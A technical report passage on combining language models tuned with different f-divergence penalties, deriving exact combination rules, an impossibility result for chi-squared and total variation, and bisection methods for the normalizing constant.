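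Under forward KL, the combination rule nearly eliminates a response whenever one model has sharply cut its probability. This is consistent with forward KL's reputation for keeping probability on everything the reference policy could produce, because the heavier the penalty for a cut, the lower the reward that a cut implies. The recovered reward varies as −β/u, where u is the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference probability. A response cut to a hundredth of its reference probability therefore has a reward 99β below that of a response that tuning left alone, compared with 4.6β under reverse KL. If the model has a weight of one half, the loss under forward KL is still 49.5β. The other model can rarely offset this loss. Since −1/u never rises above zero, raising the response's probability adds at most β/2 compared with leaving it alone.

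The other penalties differ in how sensitive a response's probability is to its reward. Differentiating the inverse of f′ shows that, with Z fixed, raising R/β by a small amount δ raises log π(y) by δ/(u f″(u)). The table gives this sensitivity, 1/(u f″(u)), and how much reward a response must lose for its ratio to fall from 1 to 1/100.

| Penalty | Sensitivity of log π to R/β | Reward lost at a ratio of 1/100 |
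|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 4.6β |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1 + u | 3.9β |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | √u | 18β |
| Forward KL | u | 99β |
| Jeffreys | u/(1 + u) | 103.6β |

Jensen-Shannon therefore behaves like reverse KL for responses that tuning made much less likely and like forward KL for those it made much more likely, while Jeffreys does the reverse. Jeffreys is about as good as forward KL for giving each model a strong veto. Jensen-Shannon gives little more protection than the log-linear rule against a response that one model has made much less likely.

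The error bounds that Wu and colleagues prove for learning from new comparisons also depend on the largest value of this sensitivity, which is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for Jeffreys and at least 1 for forward KL. In their small simulations, with ten actions and linear rewards, Jeffreys produced smaller errors than reverse KL. They measured the error under each penalty against that penalty's own optimum, so the result suggests that the Jeffreys optimum is easier to learn but doesn't show whether it is a better policy.

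### How probability falls with reward

Going from rewards to a policy, the single-objective optimum under forward KL is

π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)),

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Probability falls only as a reciprocal here, whereas under reverse KL it falls exponentially with reward. For an alpha-divergence it falls as the power 1/α of the distance from a similar constant, so at α = 1/2 it falls as an inverse square.

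If the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses and their rewards differ by β, the worse one has a probability of 0.27 under reverse KL and 0.29 under forward KL. At a difference of 10β, its probability is 0.000045 under reverse KL and 0.048 under forward KL. Forward KL is known for this slow decline, and that part of its reputation is accurate.

The same formula appears in game-playing programs. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's hand-designed rule for choosing which moves to search distributes visits approximately according to the forward KL optimum. The reward is an estimate of each move's value, and π_ref is a neural network's initial preferences among the moves. UCT, an older search rule, corresponds in the same way to the Hellinger divergence once it includes such initial preferences. Replacing AlphaZero's visit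 counts with the exact forward KL solution improved play, especially when the program could search only a little.

Forward KL can still lose variety despite this slow decline. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how training narrows a model's range of problem-solving strategies, proves that under forward KL the best strategy receives at least 1 − ε of the probability once its reward exceeds every other strategy's by β(1 − ν)/ε. Here ν is the best strategy's probability under the reference policy. If ν is one half, a lead of 50β is enough to give it 99%. Reverse KL needs 4.6β when there are only two strategies. But GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward difference of 1 amounts to 1,000β. In the example with two equally likely responses, forward KL would then give the worse one a probability of about 0.0005.

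GX-Chen and colleagues trace the reputation to a different problem, that of approximating a complicated distribution with a simple one, such as a single bell curve. A bell curve cannot match two separate peaks, so the best fit covers both under forward KL and only one under reverse KL. A flexible enough distribution can match both peaks under either divergence. When the divergence is a penalty on a reward, changing the divergence changes the target distribution.

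The experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* seem to show the opposite, since training with reverse KL produced a single style of solution and training with forward KL produced several. If all the styles were equally correct, the optimal policies cannot explain this difference, because under any strictly convex f, as under reverse KL, equally correct responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. The benefit more likely comes from the training process, perhaps because the forward KL term keeps training the model on samples from the reference policy. If so, training with forward KL could produce more varied models to combine, but applying the forward KL rule to models tuned with reverse KL would not recover variety they had already lost.

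### The rule has to match the tuning

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) examines whether the optimal policies under forward and reverse KL are interchangeable. They generally are not for the same rewards, but Daunas and colleagues prove that different divergences can give the same solution if the loss is first transformed. In the notation here, the forward KL optimum for a reward R is also the reverse KL optimum for the reward −β log(λ − R).

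This equivalence does not hold when models are combined. The log-linear rule would average the transformed rewards −β log(λ_i − R_i), whereas the user wants to average the R_i. The two differ because the average of logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. The transformation also depends on λ_i, which in turn depends on the rewards of all the other responses to the prompt.

In the three-response example, if developers tuned both models with forward KL, the log-linear rule achieves about 62% of the exact rule's improvement over π_ref on the forward KL objective. A user can't detect this mistake from the probabilities alone, so they need to know how the developers tuned each model before choosing a rule. The strong veto under forward KL is correct only if the model was tuned with forward KL and so assigned the low probability despite a large penalty.

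## Is the combined policy an average of the single-objective policies?

For every f-divergence that meets the barrier condition, the combined policy is an average in the sense that it has the smallest weighted distance to the single-objective policies. But this distance is the same as the divergence used in tuning only under reverse KL. The difference is easy to miss because many papers combine models by minimizing a divergence to each of them, and they use the same names (forward KL, chi-squared, alpha). That is a different problem and usually has a different answer.

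### Two problems that share their names

The task here is the *penalty problem*, which is to find the policy π that maximizes E_π[Σ_i w_i R_i(y)] − β D(π‖π_ref). Its only divergence term is between π and the reference policy. The *averaging problem* is to find the π that minimizes Σ_i w_i D(π‖π_i). It has one divergence term for each model π_i, and no rewards, β or reference policy.

Under reverse KL, the two problems have the same solution. Each model's tuning objective equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π_i), by the identity behind the log-linear rule. The penalty problem maximizes the weighted average of these objectives, which is the same as minimizing Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i).

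### Averaging gives generalized means

For alpha-divergences, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, solve the averaging problem over whole responses. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the unique minimizer is a normalized power mean of the models' probabilities. They number the divergences differently: their α is 1 − α here, and the exponent of their mean is 1 minus their α. In the numbering used here, the exponent is therefore simply α:

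π(y) ∝ (Σ_i w_i π_i(y)^α)^(1/α).

They prove this with a Lagrange multiplier, but regrouping the sum is quicker. Written out, the alpha-divergence is

D_α(π‖π_i) = (1 − Σ_y π(y)^(1−α) π_i(y)^α) / (α(1 − α)).

Let m(y) be the power mean on the right of the previous formula, C the sum of m(y) over all responses, and q = m/C. The models enter the weighted sum of divergences only through Σ_i w_i π_i(y)^α, which equals C^α q(y)^α. So

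Σ_i w_i D_α(π‖π_i) = (1 − C^α)/(α(1 − α)) + C^α D_α(π‖q).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = q. Taking limits gives the product at α = 0 and the linear mixture Σ_i w_i π_i(y) at α = 1.

*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to a 2007 paper by Amari. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) also states it, using the same convention for α as this report.

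When used as a penalty toward the reference, the same divergence gives a power mean with exponent −α, shifted by Z. Averaging gives exponent α, so the two results tend to differ more as α moves away from zero. The order of the arguments can't explain the change of sign, because the divergence is symmetric at α = 1/2 and the exponent is still 1/2 for averaging and −1/2 for the penalty. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) chose α = 1/2 for averaging partly because of this symmetry.

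The table shows both applied to the earlier example, where π_ref is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the models are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the weights are equal.

| Divergence | As a distance to each model | As a penalty toward π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Product: 0.444, 0.291, 0.265 | Product: 0.444, 0.291, 0.265 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | Power mean, exponent 1/2: 0.447, 0.269, 0.284 | Shifted power mean, exponent −1/2: 0.431, 0.315, 0.254 |
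| Forward KL | Linear mixture: 0.450, 0.250, 0.300 | Shifted harmonic mean: 0.409, 0.346, 0.245 |
| Chi-squared | Harmonic mean: 0.433, 0.334, 0.232 | Linear mixture: 0.450, 0.250, 0.300 |

The last entry holds only where tuning cut no response's probability to zero.

Confusing the two columns can produce a combined policy that is worse than π_ref. Suppose developers tuned both models with forward KL, and a user reads in a paper on ensembles that forward KL requires the linear mixture. If the user applies that mixture, it scores slightly below π_ref on the forward KL objective.

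Both roles can occur in one formula. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies tuning for one reward R with a weighted penalty toward several reference policies at once. With forward KL, the optimum is

π(y) = β Σ_i w_i π_ref,i(y) / (λ − R(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The linear mixture in the numerator comes from staying close to several models, and the reciprocal comes from trading that closeness against reward. With reverse KL, the references combine as a product, multiplied by exp(R/β). A response then needs some probability under every reference to survive, whereas under forward KL one reference is enough.

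### The distance that works for every f

To find the right distance for a general f, ask what objective i loses when the user runs some policy π instead of π_i. The loss is the value of E[R_i] − β D_f at π_i minus its value at π. Substitute the recovered reward R_i = β f′(π_i/π_ref) + βZ_i. The constant Z_i cancels because both policies' probabilities sum to 1, and the loss comes to β times

B(π, π_i) = D_f(π‖π_ref) − D_f(π_i‖π_ref) − Σ_y f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) · (π(y) − π_i(y)).

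This is the *Bregman divergence* generated by D_f(·‖π_ref). A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function at one point lies above its tangent plane at another. It is never negative, and for a strictly convex f it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Now average the losses with the user's weights. The value of each π_i on its own objective is fixed, and the weighted values of π add up to the objective of the penalty problem. Maximizing that objective is therefore the same as minimizing

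Σ_i w_i B(π, π_i),

and the exact rule gives the minimizer. So the combined policy is the one that costs the objectives least, on weighted average, compared with each having its own model.

For reverse KL, D_f(π‖π_ref) is Σ π log π minus a term that is linear in π. A tangent plane reproduces linear terms exactly, so they drop out, leaving B(π, π_i) = KL(π‖π_i). For forward KL, the generating function is −Σ π_ref log π plus a constant, and

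B(π, π_i) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_i(y) − log(π(y)/π_i(y)) − 1).

The bracketed term is the Itakura-Saito divergence, weighted here by π_ref. It grows in proportion to π/π_i when π gives a response much more probability than π_i does, which is another way to see the veto effect. For chi-squared, B is the squared difference between π and π_i divided by π_ref, summed over responses. A weighted sum of squared differences is smallest at the ordinary average, so the combined policy is the linear mixture in the table.

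In the forward KL example, the weighted loss is 0.217β under the exact rule, 0.235β under π_ref and 0.239β under the linear mixture. Most of the loss is unavoidable because the two objectives have different optimal policies.

Up to scale, reverse KL is the only divergence for which this distance doesn't depend on π_ref. The second derivative of π_ref f(π/π_ref) with respect to π is f″(π/π_ref)/π_ref, which is independent of π_ref only if f″(u) is a multiple of 1/u. Under any other divergence, the distance between the same two models can change with the reference model they were tuned from.

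The single-model version of this argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an expert's behavior. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) builds a reward from the gradient of the regularizer at the expert's policy and shows that training on that reward amounts to minimizing the Bregman divergence to the expert. The exact rule does the same with several experts.

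The order of the arguments matters for a Bregman divergence. Minimizing Σ_i w_i B(π_i, π), with the models first, gives the linear mixture for any f. The forward KL row of the table contains this mixture because its distance, KL(π_i‖π), is a Bregman divergence with the models first.

### Forecasters and scoring rules

Statisticians have long studied how to merge several experts' forecasts into one, a problem called *opinion pooling*. The usual methods are linear pooling (the mixture) and logarithmic pooling (the product). *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) derives both by minimizing weighted divergences. Squared distance gives the linear pool, while KL gives either a geometric average or the linear pool, depending on its direction.

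Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, tie the choice of pool to how forecasters are paid. A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the reported probabilities and the outcome that occurs, and it is proper if honesty earns the most on average. Every proper rule comes from a convex function G(p), the expected payment to an honest forecaster whose belief is p. If g is the gradient of G, their pool is the distribution p* for which

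g(p*) = Σ_i w_i g(p_i),

up to adding the same number to every entry. The logarithmic scoring rule gives logarithmic pooling, and the quadratic rule gives linear pooling.

If we set G(π) = D_f(π‖π_ref), the entries of its gradient are f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the number added to every entry is Z, and the equation becomes the exact rule. Neyman and Roughgarden's example G(p) = −Σ log p, which leads to harmonic pooling, is forward KL with a uniform reference policy. They also prove that their pool minimizes the weighted sum of Bregman divergences to the forecasts, and that it exists for all forecasts if the gradient g becomes unbounded as any probability approaches zero. The barrier condition ensures this.

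In their main theorem, the pool's score exceeds the weighted average of the experts' scores by the same amount whatever the outcome. The theorem has a counterpart for language models, where the score of a response is its recovered reward divided by β, with the constant chosen so that the best attainable objective is zero. The reward implied by the combined policy then matches the user's weighted reward, apart from a constant. In the forward KL example, this constant is 0.217, the same as the weighted loss.

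The weights mean different things in the two settings, however. In pooling, they express how much to trust each expert, and Neyman and Roughgarden show how to learn them from a record of outcomes when scores are bounded. When combining language models, the user chooses the weights according to how much each objective matters to them, so outcomes cannot determine whether safety should count for 0.6 or 0.4.

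### Averaging in practice

Chan and colleagues compared four ways of averaging: the minimum of the models' probabilities, the product, the linear mixture and the maximum, each renormalized. These are power means with exponents of minus infinity, 0, 1 and infinity. In the main comparison, they ran each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 with two different prompts and combined the two distributions with equal weights. They used 100 questions from each of five tasks and an algorithm that approximates combination over whole responses. They measured how much probability the combination gave to correct answers. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the three models.

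| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Mixture | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 25.6 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Writing database queries | 42.6 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| Producing valid JSON | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 57.9 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

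The product matched or beat the mixture in all fifteen pairings of model and task. This is partly because a mixture's probability of a correct answer is the weighted average of its components' probabilities, so it can never exceed that of the better component. The minimum and the product can exceed it, because two partly successful prompts tend to agree on the right answer and make different mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, though, no form of averaging beat the better prompt for any model.

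The same arithmetic gives a check on the measurements. With Llama writing database queries, the prompts scored 36.8% and 36.9% alone, so the mixture should score about 36.9%, but it scored 39.3%. With Phi-4 on mathematics, the mixture should score about 10%, but it scored 3.9%. Individual figures can therefore be several points off, and the small gap between the minimum and the product may be measurement error. The gap between the product and the mixture looks real, because the errors nearly cancel across all fifteen pairings. The mixture scores 54.4% overall, against a predicted 54.5%, and the product scores 58.8%.

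Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that only exponents from 0 to 1 guarantee that the combination gives every data point a log-probability at least as high as the average of the models' log-probabilities. The minimum lies far outside that range, which seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' results. But the guarantee concerns the worst case and compares the combination with the average model, while Chan and colleagues measured typical accuracy and compared it with the better prompt. An averaging rule can fail badly on a few points where the models disagree sharply and still do well overall.

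These experiments don't show which rule to use for trading off rewards. Both prompts were attempts at the same task, judged by the same standard of correctness, so agreement between them was evidence that an answer was right. A model tuned for helpfulness and one tuned for safety disagree because their developers wanted different things from them, so the fact that both find a response likely is not evidence that it is correct. The experiments also had no penalty for diverging from a reference policy and no separate rewards to trade off. To test a combination rule for the penalty problem, an experimenter would have to measure every reward, and the divergence from π_ref, at several settings of the weights.

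## Why does the method fail for chi-squared and total variation?

Every rule so far begins by recovering each model's reward from its probabilities. Under chi-squared and total variation, the optimal policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero, which shows only that the reward was below some level. Two different sets of rewards can therefore produce the same tuned models but require different combinations, so no formula based only on the models can be right for both.

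### The barrier condition

The earlier derivation of the optimal policy required the probabilities to sum to 1 but ignored the requirement that none of them be negative. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequalities, add a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response. It can be positive only where π(y) = 0. The condition for an optimum becomes

R(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0.

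If π(y) is positive, μ(y) vanishes and the reward is λ + β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)), as before. If π(y) is zero, μ(y) is unknown, and all that follows is

R(y) ≤ λ + β f′(0).

The barrier condition, that f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u falls to 0, rules out the second case, since no finite reward could satisfy the inequality. Reverse KL meets this condition even though its penalty for removing a response altogether is finite, so the best policy always keeps some probability on every response. The slope at zero is only −2 under chi-squared and −1/2 under total variation, so the second case remains possible for both. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) shows that the same condition matters for f-DPO.

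Chi-squared produces more zeros as β shrinks relative to the spread of the rewards. Write c for the cutoff λ − 2β. A response with a reward above c gets the ratio (R(y) − c)/(2β), and every other response gets zero. The ratios average 1 under π_ref, so c must make the average of max(R(y) − c, 0) under π_ref equal 2β. Suppose the rewards of responses drawn from π_ref follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The responses that get zero then hold about 18% of the reference probability if β = 0.5σ, 69% if β = 0.1σ, and 95% if β = 0.01σ.

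A language model's softmax output is never exactly zero, but this doesn't help much. Ratios of 10^−3 and 10^−9 give f′ values of −1.998 and −2.000, so the recovered rewards are almost identical however far apart the true rewards were.

### Same models, different rewards

In one example, f(u) = (u − 1)², β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform over four responses. The first objective's rewards are (10, −10, a, b), and the second's are (−10, 10, a, b).

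Suppose the model for the first objective puts all its probability on the first response. The ratio there is 4 and f′(4) = 6, so λ = 10 − 6 = 4. Giving the other responses zero probability is optimal if their rewards are at most 4 − 2 = 2. By symmetry, the second model puts all its probability on the second response. So neither model changes as a and b vary, as long as both are at most 2.

With equal weights, the weighted rewards are (0, 0, a, b), and the best combined policy depends heavily on a and b:

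| a, b | Best combined policy |
|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.4375, 0.1875 |
| 0, 2 | 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.4375 |
| −100, −100 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

In the first two rows, the favored response is a compromise that neither objective ranks first but that does best on average. Shi and colleagues make the same point with an example that has no penalty (f = 0). Each objective gives 1 to its own favorite, −1 to the other's favorite, and 1/2 to a compromise, which could be either of the remaining responses. We can't tell which one it is from the two tuned models.

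The linear mixture of the models, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), would be optimal if every response with a zero probability had the highest reward consistent with that zero. But when a = 2 and b = 0, the mixture scores −1 on the penalized objective, while the reference policy scores 0.5 and the best policy scores 0.6875.

The error can be much worse. Suppose the second response is dangerous and its reward under the first objective is −1000 instead of −10. The first model already gave it zero probability, so neither model changes, and the mixture still produces the dangerous response half the time.

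### Total variation loses even more

Under total variation, moving probability from a response to the highest-reward one increases the penalty by β per unit moved, regardless of how much has already moved. If a response's reward is more than β below the highest, the best policy moves all of its probability. If the gap is smaller than β, the response keeps its reference probability. If the gap is exactly β, moving any amount is optimal. Even a positive probability therefore shows only that the reward is within β of the highest.

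In the four-response example, total variation gives the same two point masses for any a and b below 9. But the best combined policy puts all its probability on the third response when (a, b) = (2, 0) and on the fourth when (a, b) = (0, 2). Choosing the wrong one of these two responses lowers the penalized objective by 2.

### The impossibility theorem

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3 turns this kind of example into a general result. Suppose f is not a barrier function. Pick any loss C > 0, any number of responses N ≥ 4, any number of models M ≥ 2, and any method that turns a reference policy, M tuned policies and a set of weights into one policy. Then there are a reference policy, rewards, weights and a β for which:

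- each π_i is optimal for its own reward R_i;
- some other policy π′ beats the method's output by at least C in expected weighted reward;
- π′ also beats it by at least C on the penalized objective.

The proof uses a uniform reference policy and two equally weighted models that are point masses on different responses. Any further models equal the reference policy and have zero weight. Shi and colleagues take the policy that the method returns for these inputs, find its least likely response among those that neither point mass covers, and make that response the high-reward compromise.

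Under chi-squared with N = 4, β = 1 and C = 10, their formulas give these rewards, if the third response is the one they pick:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First objective | 70 | −78 | 33 | −4 |
| Second objective | −78 | 70 | 33 | −4 |
| Equal-weight average | −4 | −4 | 33 | −4 |

The two point masses stay optimal because the other rewards do not exceed 62. The method gave the third response a probability of at most one half, so the method's expected weighted reward is at most 14.5. A point mass on the third response earns 33, which is at least 18.5 more than the method earns. If the method had favored the third response, the fourth would have received the reward of 33.

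The printed proof has a small gap because it compares penalties as if the method's output were a point mass, which it need not be. Larger rewards close the gap in general, because the penalties of any two policies on N responses differ by a bounded amount. This example doesn't need larger rewards, since the penalty on π′ is 3 and π′ still leads by at least 15.5.

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that no method can guarantee a small loss from the policies alone, but not that a method does badly on typical rewards. The rewards in the proof also have to grow with C. In the example, they range from −78 to 70, and the guaranteed loss in expected reward is one eighth of that range. Chi-squared produces a point mass only if the top response y leads every other by at least 2β/π_ref(y). That is 8β here, but it would be 2 × 10^40 β for a long text with a reference probability of 10^−40.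 Real chi-squared policies would therefore spread over many responses. They could still cut off a large share of what the reference policy produces, and the same information about those responses would be missing.

### When chi-squared models can still be combined

If every π_i gives every response some probability, the zeros never arise and each reward can be recovered exactly. The inverse of f′(u) = 2(u − 1) is 1 + s/2, so the exact rule is

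π_w(y) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y) − (Z/2) π_ref(y).

The mixture already sums to 1, so Z = 0 and the result is the linear mixture found earlier. Computing it requires neither π_ref nor a search for Z. If a weight is negative, however, the formula can give some responses negative probabilities. The optimal policy then gives those responses zero probability, and Z must change so that the remaining probabilities sum to 1.

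This exception requires that no reward be 2β or more below the average reward under π_ref. For rewards between 0 and 1, any β above 0.5 guarantees this. The condition is unlikely to hold at the much smaller values of β common in practice. Total variation has no useful version of the exception because, apart from ties, a policy with no zeros is the reference policy, and the best combination of such policies is also the reference policy.

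Access to the rewards also solves the problem. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study how to maximize one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum expected reward. They estimate both rewards from comparisons and add them with a multiplier on the second, which acts like a weight. For a strictly convex f, they replace (f′)^(−1) with a truncated inverse that returns zero whenever its input is at or below f′(0). Under chi-squared, the optimal policy for a combined reward R is

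π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (R(y) − τ)/(2β)),

where τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Given the weighted rewards, this formula produces every row of the first table above. The truncation itself is harmless. The trouble comes from trying to undo it.

Truncation makes the weights less responsive. In the first example with a = b = 0, the best policy is a point mass on the first response for every first-objective weight from 0.9 to 1, so moving the weight within that range changes nothing. Latham and Moharrami note a related difficulty for their method, where policies with zeros can make the function that determines the multiplier flat or straight over intervals. Their language experiment uses reverse KL, so it doesn't test the truncated formula.

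*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also relies on a reward model. Its method draws responses from the reference policy, scores them, and accepts or rejects them so that the output approximately follows the chi-squared optimum. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the largest reward divided by β. A weighted sum of several reward models' scores could serve as the score, but someone with only the tuned policies could not use this method.

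### Adding KL restores the barrier

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* needs to recover rewards from policies for a different purpose, which is to train directly on comparisons. Its solution is to add the reverse KL penalty to half of the chi-squared penalty:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, with f′(u) = u + log u.

The logarithm sends f′ to minus infinity at zero, so every response keeps some probability. To invert f′, exponentiate u + log u = s to get u·e^u = e^s, which means u = W(e^s), where W is the Lambert W function from the Jeffreys rule. With u_i = π_i(y)/π_ref(y) as before, the exact combination rule is therefore

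π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · W(exp(Σ_i w_i (u_i + log u_i) − Z)).

In the four-response example with a = 2 and b = 0, the first model now gives the third response a probability of about 0.016 and the fourth about 0.002. When a = 0 and b = 2, these two probabilities swap. We can therefore tell from the models which response is the compromise. In the first case, the rule combines the models into (0.182, 0.182, 0.454, 0.182).

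Without Z, the combined ratio always lies between the geometric and arithmetic means of the u_i, so the score lies between those of the log-linear rule and the linear mixture. For the three-response example used throughout, the exact rule gives probabilities of 0.445, 0.270 and 0.285, with Z = −0.165. These probabilities also lie between those the two rules give. The decoder has to run π_ref because f″(u) = 1 + 1/u is not a power of u.

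This rule does the opposite of the forward KL veto. Suppose two models have equal weight, and one made a response a hundred times likelier while the other made it a hundred times less likely. Without Z, the combined ratio is about 46, compared with 1 under the log-linear rule and 0.02 under forward KL. The chi-squared part penalizes large increases heavily, so the hundredfold increase implies a very high reward, while the cut implies only a moderately low one. A developer who wants a safety model to be able to block responses should consider this before tuning with this penalty.

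However, large increases should be rare. For rewards between 0 and R_max, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that the optimal ratio is at most 1 + R_max/β, up to a constant factor, whereas under reverse KL it can reach about exp(R_max/β). If R_max is 10β, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,000.

The paper's guarantees for a single model hold for any KL weight γ above 0 and up to 1, but the size of γ matters more when combining models. With f′(u) = u + γ log u, a reward difference of β between two responses whose probabilities have been heavily reduced changes their odds by a factor of about e^(1/γ), which is 2.7 at γ = 1 and 22,000 at γ = 0.1. When γ is small, low rewards are encoded in probabilities so tiny that training is unlikely to have set them accurately.

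Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination rule. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* evaluates models tuned for a single objective on a summarization task. The simulations by Wu and colleagues include a close variant that adds (u − 1)² instead of half of it. Like Jeffreys, this variant gave smaller errors than reverse KL, but these simulations also used a single reward. Its inverse is W(2e^(s+1))/2, so a user would need to know the exact weight on each penalty as well as which penalties were used.

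### The strong convexity assumption

Shi and colleagues assume that f is strongly convex on all positive numbers. Forward KL, like reverse KL, fails this assumption because its f″(u) = 1/u² shrinks to 0 as u grows. Jensen-Shannon, Jeffreys and the alpha family fail it too. Of the divergences listed at the start, only chi-squared satisfies it, with f″(u) = 2, but chi-squared is not a barrier function. Chi-squared plus KL is a barrier function and its f″ never falls below 1, so it meets both conditions as written.

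The other divergences satisfy a weaker version of the assumption, which is enough when the number of responses is finite. A response's ratio can never exceed 1/π_ref(y), so under forward KL f″ is at least π_ref(y)², which is positive. Latham and Moharrami state their assumption in this form, over the range of ratios that can occur. Bounds that depend on the smallest value of f″ can still become useless, because that value could be as low as 10^−80 for a text with a reference probability of 10^−40.

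## How is the normalizing constant found, and what changes if it is dropped?

The exact rule needs the normalizing constant Z under every divergence except reverse KL. When a program can list every candidate, such as the tokens in a vocabulary or the legal moves in a game, it can find Z in a few dozen steps. No program can list every possible response to a prompt, so Shi and colleagues drop Z when they rank responses. Dropping it can change which response ranks first. Under forward KL, Jensen-Shannon, Jeffreys and the alpha family, any such change favors a response that is likely under the reference policy over one with a higher weighted reward.

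### Finding Z by bisection

Write S(y) for the sum Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)), so that βS(y) is the weighted reward apart from a constant. For a trial value of Z, the combined probabilities add up to

T(Z) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · (f′)^(−1)(S(y) − Z).

T falls steadily as Z grows, because (f′)^(−1) is an increasing function, and the correct Z is the point where T equals 1.

Roulet and colleagues give two values that must lie on either side of this point. Let y* be the response with the highest S.

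- At the lower end, Z = S(y*) − f′(1/π_ref(y*)). The ratio of y* is then 1/π_ref(y*), so y* alone has probability 1 and T is at least 1.
- At the upper end, Z = S(y*) − f′(1). The ratio of y* is then 1 and no other response has a higher one, so T is at most 1.

The algorithm computes T at the midpoint. If T is above 1, the midpoint becomes the new lower end; otherwise, it becomes the new upper end. Each step halves the interval, so after t steps the error is at most the original width divided by 2^t. For divergences that fail the barrier condition, the algorithm uses the same truncated inverse as Latham and Moharrami.

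The following example has four responses and two equally weighted models, both tuned with forward KL, so f′(u) = −1/u:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| π_1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| π_2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| S | −1.667 | −0.345 | −10.25 | −10.25 |

B has the highest S, so the lower end is −0.345 + 0.1 = −0.245 and the upper end is −0.345 + 1 = 0.655. The first four steps are:

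| Trial Z | T(Z) | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.205 | 0.49 | −0.245 to 0.205 |
| −0.020 | 0.65 | −0.245 to −0.020 |
| −0.132 | 0.84 | −0.245 to −0.132 |
| −0.189 | 1.02 | −0.189 to −0.132 |

After 20 steps the interval is less than a millionth wide, and Z is −0.1843. The exact probabilities are 0.337, 0.623, 0.020 and 0.020.

When the weights are non-negative, the search can start with 0 as its upper end if 0 is lower than the current one. For all the barrier divergences discussed so far, f′ is concave, so the quasi-arithmetic mean of the ratios never exceeds their ordinary average. The constant-free scores therefore sum to at most 1, so T(0) ≤ 1 and Z ≤ 0. Z is 0 only if the models agree on every response.

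The search for the constant adds little computation. Thirty steps over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens take about a million evaluations of (f′)^(−1), whereas a model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations to produce one token. When Roulet and colleagues replaced the softmax at the end of an image classifier with an f-softargmax computed by bisection, the running time stayed about the same. Running π_ref takes more computation than the search, but the constant-free rule avoids it under forward KL and the alpha family.

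### The same constant in tree search

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* had earlier used bisection to find this constant for game-playing programs, to compute the forward KL optimum over the available moves. The upper end of its search interval is the same as the one above, but the lower end depends on every move, not only the best one. No move can have a probability above 1, so Z must be at least S(y) − f′(1/π_ref(y)) for every y. The largest of these values is the tightest lower end that this argument gives.

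Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use Newton's method instead. It starts from the lower end, and each step moves to the point where the current tangent to T reaches 1. Under forward KL, T is convex, so its tangents lie below it and no step can overshoot. The same holds for every divergence with a concave f′, including Jensen-Shannon, Jeffreys and the alpha family. In the four-response example, Newton's method goes from −0.245 to −0.207, −0.187 and −0.184, and its fourth step is correct to six decimal places. Bisection needs about 20 steps for similar accuracy.

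Frankston and Howard solve for the constant throughout the search tree, not only at the current position. A search of 1,024 simulations in the board game Othello took 8.9 milliseconds on a desktop computer, including the neural network evaluations.

### The bracket in Proposition 1

Shi and colleagues also propose bisection. The search interval in their Proposition 1 has the same upper end as that of Roulet and colleagues, but its lower end is min_y S(y) − f′(1). At that value, the response with the lowest S would have a ratio of 1 and all the others would have a higher ratio, so T would be at least 1.

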